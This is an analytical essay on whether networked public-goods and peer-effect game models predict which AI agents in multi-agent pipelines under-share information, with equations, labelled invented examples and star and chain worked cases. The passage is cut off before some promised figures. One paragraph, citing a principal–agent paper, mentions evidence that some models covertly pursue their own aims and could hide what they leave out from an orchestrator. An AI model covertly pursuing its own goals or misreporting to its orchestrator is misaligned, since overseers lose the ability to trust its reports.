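# Do networked public-goods models predict which agents under-share information in multi-agent AI systems with a shared reward?

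## Information sharing as a shared good in teams of AI agents

A multi-agent AI system, or pipeline, is a group of AI agents that work on parts of one task and pass results to one another. Each agent is usually a large language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search or a code editor. It has a limited budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and by which providers charge), turns or computing time, so sharing what it has found leaves less for its own part of the task. Economists have long studied the same trade-off in human teams. Some of their models, above all a network game that Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou published in 2006, use a map of who benefits from whose effort to predict how hard each member will work and how far this falls short of what would be best for the group. These models were not built for language models, and whether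 they correctly predict which AI agents will under-share information is an open question.

Many pipelines have one agent in charge. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models fill that role, describes an orchestrator that plans the task, creates subagents as it goes, gives each a role, a model, tools and a prompt, and combines their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial example, in which a lead agent breaks a user's question into parts and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent searches with its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and returns condensed findings.

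An example in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, illustrates the trade-off. Four agents research one question using different sources: academic literature, industry reports, patent filings and news. The literature agent finds a key researcher whose company the industry agent ought to examine. Suppose the literature agent has three searches left. It could use them to fill a gap in its own review, which would be production effort. Or it could use them to confirm the company's name and check that the researcher still works there, then write a note that the industry agent could act on. This would be communication effort, and it would do almost nothing for the literature review.

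The effort needed to share the note, and which agents receive it, depend on the channel. With an orchestrator, the note has to go through the orchestrator, which must recognize that it matters to the industry agent before passing it on. In Anthropic's research system, as its engineers first described it, the note could not be passed on this way during a round of searches, because the lead agent waited for every subagent to finish and could not steer any of them in the meantime. A shared store that all four agents can read and write lets them share the note without an intermediary. Direct messages do too, but they can require more work from the sender. In the experimental feature of Anthropic's coding tool described in the manual *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, an agent that wants to reach everyone must send a separate message to each recipient.

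An agent that passes on little information may be working as its designer intended, because designers have their own reasons to keep communication short. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent runs use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on an equivalent task, because of duplicated context, coordination messages and summaries for hand-offs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lingming Zhang, 2026) found that parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about one to five percentage points on randomly drawn coding tasks, at up to 3.8 times the cost of one agent, though they helped more on hard tasks. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) now advises developers on when to use fewer subagents.

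### Why a finding resembles a public good

Economists call a good public when it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard case and also counts scientific ideas, such as the idea of a steam engine, though not any particular steam engine.

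The note about the researcher's company is non-rival in the same way. If the patent agent uses it to look up the company's filings, the industry agent loses nothing. Whether agents can be excluded depends on the channel. Every agent can read a note in a shared store, but a direct message reaches only one agent, which makes it more like a club good, a good that is non-rival but excludable, such as a film in a cinema. The benefit is also local, like that of a playground used mainly by nearby families. The company's name is very useful to the industry agent but of little use to the news agent.

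The analogy is imperfect because reading shared information uses tokens too. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, agents distracted each other with excessive updates. More sharing is therefore not always better, and "under-sharing" can only be defined relative to some best amount.

Still, the sender bears the burden of sending, while the others get most of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists the conditions under which this becomes a free-rider problem: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing is likely to leave a member worse off, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do.

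The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods gives an example in which Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. Each person's payoff is the value they get from the outcome minus their private cost, which is the part of the cost they bear themselves. If both contribute, each pays 75 and has a payoff of 25. If Bob contributes alone, he pays the full 150 and his payoff is −50, while Sally's is 100. If neither contributes, both payoffs are 0. Each is better off not contributing, whatever the other does, so there is no station. That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can gain by changing only their own choice. It is also inefficient, since both would prefer 25 to 0.

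Agents in a pipeline can contribute to different degrees, and one agent's effort can change another's incentive to contribute. If knowing the company's name makes the industry agent's search more productive, the industry agent searches more, and economists call the two agents' efforts strategic complements. If the note already answers what the industry agent was about to look up, the industry agent can stop, and the efforts are strategic substitutes.

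*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) includes a game of substitutes. Each round, a language-model agent either takes a safe reward of 10 or pays 8 to try an option of unknown value. The option is worth 24 to every agent, a net gain of 16, but no agent knows this until one of them tries it. A single trial reveals the value to every agent that can observe it, so an agent that expects another to try the option has a reason to wait.

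### The network as a table of benefits

With more than two agents, it matters who benefits from whom. Elliott and Golub (2021), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, represent this as a network. Each agent is a node, and the weight on the link from one agent to another is the receiver's marginal gain from a small extra unit of the sender's effort, measured by how much effort of its own the receiver would put in to get that unit. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* (2016) works directly with the underlying table of who depends on whom.

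A network of benefits may not match the communication channels in the pipeline. Two agents can have an open channel but nothing useful to send through it. The literature and industry agents have a strong link in the table of benefits, even if no channel connects them.

The numbers for the four research agents are invented to show how such a table works. Each row gives how much one agent gains from one unit of communication effort by each of the others.

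| Gain to | from Literature | from Industry | from Patents | from News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Industry | 3 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Patents | 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| News | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |

Write $x_i$ for agent $i$'s communication effort and $w_{ij}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$. Writing up a finding may also tidy the agent's own report, so let each unit bring the agent itself a benefit $b_i$. Let the private cost be $x_i^2/2$, which rises ever faster as notes eat into the agent's own task. The payoff is then

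$$u_i = b_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}x_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}\,x_j .$$

At effort $x_i$, a little more effort lowers the agent's payoff by $x_i$ per unit and raises it by $b_i$ per unit. A self-interested agent therefore stops at $x_i = b_i$, ignoring what the others would gain per unit, which is the sum of the agent's column. The group's total payoff is highest when every agent exerts effort equal to $b_i$ plus its column sum. The agent's shortfall is the difference between these two levels, which in this simple case is the column sum. With $b$ at 4, 3, 2 and 1, the figures are as follows.

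| Agent | Effort in equilibrium | Best effort for the group | Shortfall | Benefit received from others, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 4 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Industry | 3 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Patents | 2 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| News | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

### Three meanings of free-riding

Which of these agents is the free-rider depends on the definition. If free-riding means low effort, the free-rider is the news agent. If it means a large shortfall from the efficient level, the free-rider is the literature agent, even though it works harder than any of the others. If it means gaining more from others than they gain in return, the free-rider is the industry agent, which gains 15 points from the others' notes while its own notes bring them 6.

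The choice of meaning matters in practice. An engineer who looked for the agent that shares least would find the news agent, but bringing it up to its best level would add half a point to the group's total, compared with 18 points for doing the same with the literature agent.

In ordinary usage, "free riding" suggests living off others, which can mislead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding, when nobody contributes there is a free rider problem but no free riding, because there are no contributions to benefit from. The quantity of interest in the network models is the shortfall, together with its cause. An agent contributes less than is best for the group because it bears the burden of contributing while others get much of the benefit. An agent that contributes too little because it does not know that anyone needs the information, or because it writes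 poor summaries, is under-providing but not free riding.

"Efficient" can also be defined in more than one way. At the efforts that maximise the group's total, the literature agent's own payoff drops from 10 to −6, so a self-interested literature agent would refuse unless it got something in return. Elliott and Golub use the stricter standard of Pareto efficiency, which an outcome meets when no change would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Improvements by that standard depend on loops, in which one agent's extra effort helps a second agent, which then does more for a third, and so on until the first agent benefits. In their example with four agents, we couldn't tell from each agent's own links which one matters most, because the agent that offers the smallest benefits is the only one the group cannot do without, since every loop runs through it.

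The invented case leaves out complements and substitutes, because each agent's best choice is the same whatever the others do. When efforts are complements or substitutes, an agent's best choice depends on its neighbours' choices, which depend on their own neighbours' choices, so the agent's position in the whole network matters.

### Training and use

A subagent's payoff, unlike Bob's or Sally's, has no obvious meaning, and what it stands for differs between training and use.

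During training, developers run a model on many tasks and give each result a score, called the reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever led to high rewards becomes more likely. The prompts, tools and software around the model stay fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) surveys how this works for teams. When one reward covers the whole team, developers have to work out how much each agent's action contributed, a problem called credit assignment. The longer the run, the harder it is to tell the effect of one decision from noise.

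Incentives can affect how much an agent shares through training. If writing a note lowers the literature agent's own score and raises only the industry agent's, training on individual scores will make such notes rarer. With a team reward, the effect of training depends on whether the agents split the reward or each receive the full amount.

Often, though, training does not affect whether agents share information. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a pipeline in which reinforcement learning updated only the orchestrator. The developers froze the subagents and excluded their work from the training objective because training everything together made credit assignment ambiguous and learning unstable. The subagents' sharing behavior therefore did not come from that reward. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) observed that many multi-agent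 systems relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that joint training would follow. Zhang's survey found no public statement on whether OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code is trained for coordination between agents.

During use, the agent's weights no longer change and it receives no payoff. The operator pays for its tokens. The agent acts on a prompt, and Anthropic advises that a subagent's prompt contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A literature agent with clear boundaries may leave out the researcher's company simply because companies are outside its task. An economist watching the output would see an agent that looks after its own part and neglects the others, even though no payoff led it to do so.

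The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout argues that reward shapes the network during training, but that the resulting agent need not value reward or pursue it. Others think that language models do end up aiming at reward. On either view, an agent in use can behave as if it had payoffs, because training left it with such habits or because its prompt describes a game with points to win. The payoff function is therefore a hypothesis about behaviour, and it needs testing in a way that a worker's wage does not.

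Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more willing to apply economics directly. They compare an orchestrator to an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. A subagent has read things that the orchestrator has not, and its reasoning may stay hidden, so the orchestrator cannot easily check what it left out. But they also say that hidden information does no harm by itself while agents report truthfully and share the orchestrator's goals. Harm also requires conflicting goals, and for these they cite evidence that some models covertly pursue their own aims. The literature agent has hidden information, but it is much less clear whether it has anything like a conflicting interest.

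### Position and cause

We therefore need to find out whether an agent's position in the network of benefits predicts how much it under-shares, and whether it under-shares for the reason in the models, which is that it bears the burden of sharing while others benefit.

Even if an agent's position in the network predicts how much it under-shares, that would not establish why it under-shares. Suppose the literature agent has the largest shortfall, as in the invented table, but only because it doesn't know that the industry agent could use the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would class this as a coordination problem, because the obstacle is missing information rather than conflicting interests. An observer would still see the pattern the models predict, since the agent whose findings matter to the most others also has the most opportunities to leave something out.

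Telling the two apart takes experiments that change one thing at a time. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) requires an agent to spend effort acquiring information that another agent needs, and measures acquiring, communicating and using it separately. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) remove the effort of helping entirely because much everyday help, such as sharing documentation, takes almost no effort. An agent that withholds information in their setting therefore cannot be doing it to save effort. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) gives agents a shared message board without telling them to use it, then varies how many queries each agent has and how far their tasks overlap.

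If agents under-share because writing notes is a burden on the sender, making notes easier to write or giving the sender a larger part of the gain should shrink the shortfall, and telling the sender who needs what should do little. If they under-share because they don't know who needs what, telling them should shrink the shortfall, and the other two changes should do little.

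## The Ballester–Calvó-Armengol–Zenou model: who works most and who falls shortest

The invented example of the four research agents left out complements, which make an agent's best choice depend on what the others do. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) worked out how self-interested agents behave when these effects operate across a network. Economists have since applied the model to pupils, criminals and firms that do joint research. Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, presents it as research effort in a group project, which is closer to an agent pipeline than those applications are.

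### From payoffs to effort

Each agent $i$ chooses an effort $x_i \ge 0$. In the simplest version of the game, which Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2014), in *Efficient Networks in Games with Local Complementarities*, also use, the payoff is

$$u_i = \alpha x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}x_i^2 + \varphi \sum_j g_{ij}\,x_i x_j .$$

Here $\alpha$ is what an agent gains from a unit of effort when it works alone, and $x_i^2/2$ is its private cost. The number $g_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ benefits from agent $j$'s effort and 0 otherwise, and $\varphi$ is the strength of these benefits. The last term is a product, so what agent $i$ gains from agent $j$ depends on how hard agent $i$ works. For example, an industry agent with ten searches to run gains a lot from learning a company's name, while one that will not search gains nothing. *ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave this payoff function to language-model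 agents that also chose their own links.

A little more effort brings agent $i$ a gain of $\alpha + \varphi\sum_j g_{ij}x_j$ per unit and costs it $x_i$ per unit. It therefore stops where the two are equal:

$$x_i = \alpha + \varphi\sum_j g_{ij}x_j .$$

This is the agent's best reply to the others. It rises with their efforts, so the efforts are strategic complements. In a Nash equilibrium every agent plays its best reply at once. If $G$ is the table of the $g_{ij}$, $I$ the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, then $x = \alpha\mathbf{1} + \varphi Gx$, which has the solution

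$$x^* = \alpha\,(I-\varphi G)^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

Substituting the best reply into the payoff gives each agent $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i^*)^2$. The agent that works most in this game therefore also earns the highest payoff, so its heavy workload is not evidence that others are exploiting it.

### Centrality as a count of walks

The inverse matrix looks opaque, but it is a way of counting. As long as the sum converges,

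$$(I-\varphi G)^{-1}\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1} + \varphi G\mathbf{1} + \varphi^2G^2\mathbf{1} + \dots$$

and the entry for agent $i$ in $G^k\mathbf{1}$ is the number of walks of length $k$ that start at $i$. A walk is a sequence of steps along links, and it may pass through the same agent more than once. Each agent's equilibrium effort is therefore $\alpha$ times the number of walks that start at it, where a walk of length $k$ counts for only $\varphi^k$. This count is the agent's Bonacich centrality.

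The measure comes from sociology. In *Power and Centrality*, Bonacich (1987) wanted an index in which a person's standing depends on the standing of their contacts. He imagined a hierarchy in which A commands B, and B commands C and D. When only direct links count, B ranks first. As longer walks gain weight, A catches up because its orders reach C and D through B, and it overtakes B once the weight passes one half. Bonacich read the weight as the chance that someone who receives a message passes it on, so a person's centrality is the expected number of messages they set off. In the 2006 game, the weight $\varphi$ is instead how much harder agent $i$ works when a neighbour works one unit harder. Whoever depends on $i$ then works $\varphi^2$ units harder, and so on.

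In a star network, a hub and each of its three leaves benefit from each other's effort, but the leaves are not linked to one another. The hub might be an orchestrator and the leaves its subagents. The count below uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.2$.

| Length of walk | Weight | Walks from the hub | Running total, hub | Walks from a leaf | Running total, leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
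| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 3 | 1.72 | 3 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 9 | 1.792 | 3 | 1.344 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 9 | 1.806 | 9 | 1.358 |

The running totals settle at about 1.82 for the hub and 1.36 for each leaf. Agents could reach the equilibrium without solving any equations. Golub describes a process in which every agent plays its best reply each round to what the others did in the round before. If all four start from zero, their efforts after each round equal the running totals.

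The number of walks in the star triples with every two extra steps, so it grows on average by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, per step. That factor is the largest eigenvalue of $G$, usually written $\mu_1(G)$. Each extra step also multiplies a walk's weight by $\varphi$. The sum stays finite only if the weights shrink faster than the number of walks grows, which means $\varphi\mu_1(G) < 1$. Ballester and colleagues prove that under this condition the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which every agent makes some effort. For the star, $\varphi$ must stay below about 0.58. Above that, each round of replies is larger than the last, and effort grows without limit.

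### The best effort for the group

A self-interested agent ignores what its effort does for others. One more unit from agent $i$ raises the payoff of each agent $j$ that benefits from it by $\varphi x_j$. If we add these gains to the agent's own and look for the efforts that maximise the total payoff, the condition for each agent becomes

$$x_i = \alpha + \varphi\sum_j g_{ij}x_j + \varphi\sum_j g_{ji}x_j ,$$

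and the efficient efforts are

$$x^{e} = \alpha\,\bigl(I-\varphi(G+G^{T})\bigr)^{-1}\mathbf{1}.$$

$G^T$ is $G$ with its rows and columns swapped, so each agent's row lists the agents it helps rather than those that help it. When all links run both ways, $G^T$ and $G$ are identical, and Belhaj and colleagues note that the best effort for the group is then Bonacich centrality with $\varphi$ doubled.

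The shortfall is the difference between the two profiles. A little algebra splits it into parts with different causes:

$$x^{e}-x^{*} = \varphi G^{T}x^{e} + \varphi G\,(x^{e}-x^{*}).$$

The term $\varphi G^{T}x^{e}$ is the benefit to others that the agent ignores. The other term is the shortfall the agent inherits from its neighbours: when they do too little, its own effort is less productive, so it does less too. Only $\varphi G^{T}x^{e}$ corresponds to free-riding. An agent whose whole shortfall is inherited would work no harder if it cared about the group, because it is already responding correctly to its neighbours' low effort.

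### A hub and three leaves

In the star, the hub's effort in equilibrium is 1.82 and a leaf's is 1.36, while the efficient efforts are 4.23 and 2.69.

| Agent | Effort in equilibrium | Best effort for the group | Shortfall | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff at the best efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 1.82 | 4.23 | 2.41 | 1.65 | 2.12 |
| Each leaf | 1.36 | 2.69 | 1.33 | 0.93 | 1.35 |

The hub works hardest but also has the largest shortfall, both in units and as a share of its socially optimal effort (57%, against 49% for a leaf). It works more because its links to three leaves make its effort more productive. But its effort also helps all three leaves, so it ignores more of the benefit to others than a leaf does when choosing how much to work.

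The total payoff in equilibrium is 4.44, about 72% of the attainable 6.15. Golub shows that in networks whose links run both ways, the best total is at most $(1-\rho)^2/(1-2\rho)$ times the equilibrium total, where $\rho = \varphi\mu_1(G)$, however much agents differ in what they gain from working alone. For this star the ratio is 1.39, so the equilibrium always achieves at least 71.9% of the best total. The four agents here have equal private incentives, and their equilibrium is already very close to that lower bound.

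Adding links makes agents work harder but can widen the gap. Ballester and colleagues prove that a denser network always raises total effort. Suppose two of the leaves start to benefit from each other. Their efforts rise from 1.36 to 1.74, the hub's rises to 1.98, and that of the leaf with no new link rises slightly, to 1.40. The total payoff increases from 4.44 to 5.97, but the attainable total increases more, to 14.35, so the team now achieves only about 42% of what it could. An operator who saw four busier agents and better results could not tell from this that the shortfall had grown.

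The analysis so far gives every agent the same $\alpha$. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, point out that when agents differ in what they gain from working alone, effort no longer follows centrality in any simple way. An orchestrator might well gain less from its own effort, since no part of the task is assigned to it alone. If the hub's $\alpha$ is 0.5 and each leaf's stays at 1, all four agents make the same effort in equilibrium, 1.25, but the hub's position still makes its shortfall about twice a leaf's (2.02 against 1.06).

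### A one-way chain

Information in a pipeline often flows in one direction. Suppose agent A gathers sources, agent B analyses them and agent C writes the report. A's effort makes B's more productive, and B's makes C's more productive, but nothing flows back. In the model's notation, $g_{BA}$ and $g_{CB}$ are 1 and every other $g_{ij}$ is 0.

Ballester and colleagues assume mutual links in their main theorem but remark that the proof does not depend on this. Equilibrium effort is still Bonacich centrality when links run one way, as long as $\varphi$ times the spectral radius of $G$ (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. A chain has no loops, so every walk in it ends and its spectral radius is 0, which means there is a unique equilibrium at any $\varphi$. But the efficient profile depends on each link in both directions, and for this chain it exists only when $\varphi$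 is below about 0.71.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varphi = 0.2$, A's effort is 1 because nobody helps it. B's effort is $1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.2$, and C's is $1 + 0.2 \times 1.2 = 1.24$.

| Agent | Effort in equilibrium | Best effort for the group | Shortfall | Shortfall as a share of the best effort | From ignoring benefits to others | Inherited from upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 23% | 0.30 | 0 |
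| B | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.32 | 21% | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| C | 1.24 | 1.30 | 0.06 | 5% | 0 | 0.06 |

A has the largest proportional shortfall. B's is slightly larger in absolute terms, but part of it exists only because A supplies too little. C barely falls short, and none of its shortfall is free-riding, because its effort helps no other agent. Telling C to put the team first would therefore change nothing, but better material from B would bring it up to its best level.

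A and C would make the same effort in the best case for the group. In equilibrium their efforts differ because an agent responds to the links through which it receives help and ignores those through which it gives help. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* calls the first kind dependencies and the second influences, and shows that influences do not affect equilibrium effort, though they do affect the efficient level. This is easy to get backwards when judging centrality from a diagram of a pipeline. The agent whose findings travel furthest downstream is central in the sense of Bonacich's messages, but the centrality that determines effort is highest for C, at the receiving end.

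Golub's measure for the opposite direction, keyness, is how much the team's total effort rises when one agent's private incentive rises slightly. In the chain, keyness is 1.24 for A, 1.2 for B and 1 for C, the same values as their efforts, in reverse order. A small bonus for effort therefore raises total effort most when it goes to A, the agent at the start of the chain, who works least.

Such a bonus may be the only way to get A to do more. At the chain's efficient efforts, B and C are better off than in equilibrium, but A's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.45. A's payoff depends only on its own effort, so any change from 1 makes it worse off. The equilibrium is therefore already Pareto efficient, although it does not maximise the total payoff. In the star, all four agents gain from moving to the efficient efforts together, because the hub and the leaves benefit from each other's extra work,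 so they could in principle agree to work harder without an outside reward. Elliott and Golub found the same dependence on loops.

The chain loses little overall. In equilibrium it reaches about 96% of the attainable total, compared with 72% for the star, because it has fewer links and no feedback. According to Golub, it is an open question whether the loss has a general bound when links run one way.

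### Crowding

The game that Ballester and colleagues actually analyse is richer than the simple version. They start from any pattern of pairwise effects, positive or negative, and split it into three components: each agent's own rising cost, a uniform effect by which everyone's effort makes everyone else's less worthwhile, and a network of local benefits on top. The payoff becomes

$$u_i = \alpha x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta-\gamma)x_i^2 - \gamma\sum_{j} x_i x_j + \lambda\sum_j g_{ij}x_i x_j ,$$

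where $\beta$ governs the agent's own rising cost, $\lambda$ is the strength of the local benefits, and $\gamma$ is that of the uniform negative effect, which they call global substitutability. Among criminals it might be competition for the same targets. In a pipeline it could be crowding in a shared store, where every extra entry makes all the others harder to find.

The equilibrium hardly changes in form. If $b_i$ is agent $i$'s Bonacich centrality, now with weight $\lambda/\beta$, and $b$ is the sum over all agents, then

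$$x_i^* = \frac{\alpha}{\beta+\gamma b}\,b_i .$$

Crowding scales every agent's effort down by the same factor, so each agent's share of total effort still equals its share of total centrality, and the ranking of who works most does not change.

Crowding can change who falls short. In the same star with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and a mild crowding effect of $\gamma = 0.1$, the hub's equilibrium effort is 1.14 and each leaf's is 0.86. The efforts that maximise total payoff are 1.37 for the hub and 0.85 for each leaf. The hub still does too little, but the leaves now do slightly too much, because a leaf's extra effort reduces the other two leaves' payoffs by more than it raises the hub's. Without crowding, all three leaves did too little, and ranking the agents by effort would not reveal this change.

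### Budgets

An agent in a pipeline also has a limited budget, but the equations so far put no upper limit on effort. Bramoullé and Kranton study games that do have a limit, as when a pupil cannot study for more than twenty-four hours in a day. The limit guarantees that an equilibrium exists even when complements are strong. It also weakens the link between effort and centrality, and they say that little is known in general about how position affects effort once some agents have reached the limit. However, if agents differ only in position and one agent's neighbours include all of another's, the agent with more neighbours works at least as hard.

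A budget can reverse the prediction about shortfalls. Suppose that no agent in the original star, without crowding, can exceed an effort of 1.5. The hub would otherwise choose more, so it stops at 1.5, and each leaf then chooses 1.3. The group does best within the limit when every agent chooses 1.5, so only the leaves fall short. This may be the more realistic case for an orchestrator that regularly exhausts its context window or its budget of turns.

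An agent at its limit also stops changes from spreading through the network. Bramoullé and Kranton call such an agent a dam. In the unconstrained star, an improvement to one leaf makes the hub work harder, which leads the other leaves to work harder too. If the hub is already at its limit of 1.5 and would prefer to do more, it cannot respond, and the other leaves' effort does not change.

### The key player

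The 2006 paper takes its title from the question of which agent a planner should remove to reduce total effort the most. The planner is abstract, and the paper mentions several applications, including crime, conformist behaviour and research agreements between firms. For a pipeline, the same calculation shows which agent's failure would most reduce the other agents' efforts.

Removing an agent takes away its own effort and also makes everyone who depended on it, directly or through others, work less. Ballester and colleagues show that when links run both ways the total loss is proportional to a quantity that they call intercentrality,

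$$c_i = \frac{b_i^2}{m_{ii}},$$

where $m_{ii}$ is the part of agent $i$'s centrality that comes from walks that start and end at $i$. The key player is the agent with the highest $c_i$. For a given centrality, an agent matters more to the others if fewer of its walks merely lead back to itself.

Their example has eleven players. Ten of them form two groups of five, and everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it. Player 1 bridges the groups, with links to two members of each. Player 2 is one of the four members linked to player 1 and has five links, one more than player 1. Player 3 is a group member who is not linked to player 1. Each step of a walk has weight $a$, which corresponds to $\varphi$.

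| Player | Centrality, a = 0.1 | Intercentrality, a = 0.1 | Centrality, a = 0.2 | Intercentrality, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bridge) | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| 2 (next to the bridge) | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| 3 (inside a group) | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Player 2 works hardest whether effects are weak or strong, but it is the key player only when they are weak. When they are strong, the key player is player 1, the bridge between the two groups. With $a = 0.2$, the eleven centralities add up to 91.67. Removing player 1 separates the groups and lowers each remaining member's centrality to 5, for a total of 50. Removing player 2 leaves a total of 51.33. Losing player 1 lowers the total more because all the feedback between the groups passes through it. Player 2 has more links, but most of them duplicate others within its group, and the group's other members can still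 stimulate each other without it.

This example is rather finely balanced, and it depends on a value of $a$ close to about 0.213, the limit at which efforts grow without bound. It still shows that the most active agent and the most important one can differ, even when all agents are identical apart from their position in the network.

Choosing key players one at a time also fails to find the pair whose removal lowers the total most. Removing the bridge and then the best remaining target lowers the total to 35, but removing player 2 and its counterpart in the other group lowers it to 24.4. *Structural Interventions in Networks* (2021) extends the analysis to key groups and key links in several related games whose equilibria also depend on Bonacich centralities.

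For one-way links, Ballester and colleagues replace one of the two factors $b_i$ with the weighted count of walks that end at $i$. In the chain from A to C, this gives 1.24 for A, 1.44 for B and 1.24 for C. So B is the key player, while C works hardest and A has the largest proportional shortfall. A designer should look at B when deciding which agent to back up in case it fails, and at A when deciding where to reward extra effort.

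### How far this is a public-goods model

The 2006 model is a game of complements with spillovers, so the label "public goods" needs care. Each agent's effort benefits others, as it would with a public good, but an agent gains from its neighbours only to the extent that it works itself. An agent that does nothing gets nothing, so no agent can free-ride, and every agent contributes at least $\alpha$ even if it cares only about itself.

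Economists use the term "public good" differently. In Bramoullé and Kranton's local public goods, efforts are substitutes, which leads to a different ranking of agents. Golub uses a stricter definition for his own public-goods model, in which every agent would always prefer to do less, so nobody contributes in equilibrium. *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* treats any non-rival good as public, whether efforts are complements or substitutes.

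That last paper also shows why a shortfall can't be inferred from behaviour alone. Its agents have a different payoff function from those of the 2006 game but can have the same best replies, and therefore the same equilibrium efforts. Yet in its version of complements, a neighbour's extra effort makes an agent worse off, and the agent works harder to make up the loss, as a firm might step up its research to keep pace with a rival. Those agents work too much from the group's point of view. Two teams could therefore behave identically while one under-contributes and the other over-contributes. To tell which kind of team a pipeline is, we would need evidence about who gained from the work, not just a log of how hard each agent worked and how it reacted to the others.

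A closer precedent than crime or schools comes from computing. In *A Study of Nash Equilibrium in Contribution Games for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Corbo, Calvó-Armengol and Parkes use payoffs of the same linear-quadratic form for people who contribute content to a file-sharing network. They again find that when there is a unique equilibrium, Bonacich centrality determines it. Contributing content is the only activity in that setting, so it is natural to describe each participant with a single number.

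It is less natural for AI agents, because the links in the 2006 game are not communication channels. Belhaj and colleagues distinguish their work from the economics of how organisations transmit information on the same grounds, because links in their setting carry peer effects. If the literature agent works harder, the industry agent benefits automatically, and nobody has to write a note or decide whether to send it. The single effort variable $x_i$ combines the searches that the literature agent runs for its own review with those it runs to confirm a company's name for another agent. An agent that uses its whole budget on excellent work and shares none of it would count as a high contributor. A model of that agent needs separate variables for production effort and communication effort, and a budget that forces a choice between them.

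## When one agent's information replaces another's work, the prediction reverses

In the 2006 game, an agent works harder when its neighbours do. Much of the information agents share has the opposite effect, because it saves the receiver work. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) studied goods with this effect in *Public goods in networks*. These goods benefit everyone linked to the person who provides them. They found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and the rest free-ride.

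Agent $i$'s payoff in this game is

$$u_i = b\Bigl(x_i + \delta\sum_j g_{ij}x_j\Bigr) - \kappa x_i .$$

Here $x_i$ is the information that agent $i$ gathers, $\kappa$ is the cost of gathering a unit, and $b$ is a benefit that grows more slowly the more information the agent already has. The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how well a neighbour's information replaces the agent's own. An agent wants information up to the point where one more unit is worth only what it costs. If we choose units so that this amount is 1, the best reply is

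$$x_i = \max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\delta\sum_j g_{ij}x_j\Bigr).$$

The agent gathers only the information it wants beyond what its neighbours supply, and if they supply enough, it gathers nothing. The 2007 results are for $\delta = 1$, where a neighbour's information fully replaces the agent's own. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, solved the game for every value of $\delta$. As in the 2006 game, benefits travel along the links automatically, so an agent that gathers nothing is not withholding information, because it has gathered none to share.

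### The same star with the opposite sign

In the star from the previous section, with a hub, three leaves and $\delta = 0.2$, the best replies are $h = 1 - 0.6\,l$ and $l = 1 - 0.2\,h$, where $h$ is the amount the hub gathers and $l$ the amount each leaf gathers. The hub therefore gathers about 0.45 and each leaf about 0.91. The hub now works least, although it worked most in the same star with complements of the same strength, where its effort was 1.82 and each leaf's was 1.36.

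As $\delta$ rises, the hub gathers even less. At $\delta = 1/3$, three leaves that each gather 1 give the hub all the information it wants, so it gathers none. Bramoullé and colleagues show that for any $\delta$ from $1/3$ up to 1, the only equilibrium has the hub at 0 and each leaf at 1.

To calculate the shortfalls, we need a specific benefit function. The examples in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks* use $b(z) = 1 - e^{-z}$ and a cost of $1/e$ per unit, which give the following figures for the star at $\delta = 0.2$.

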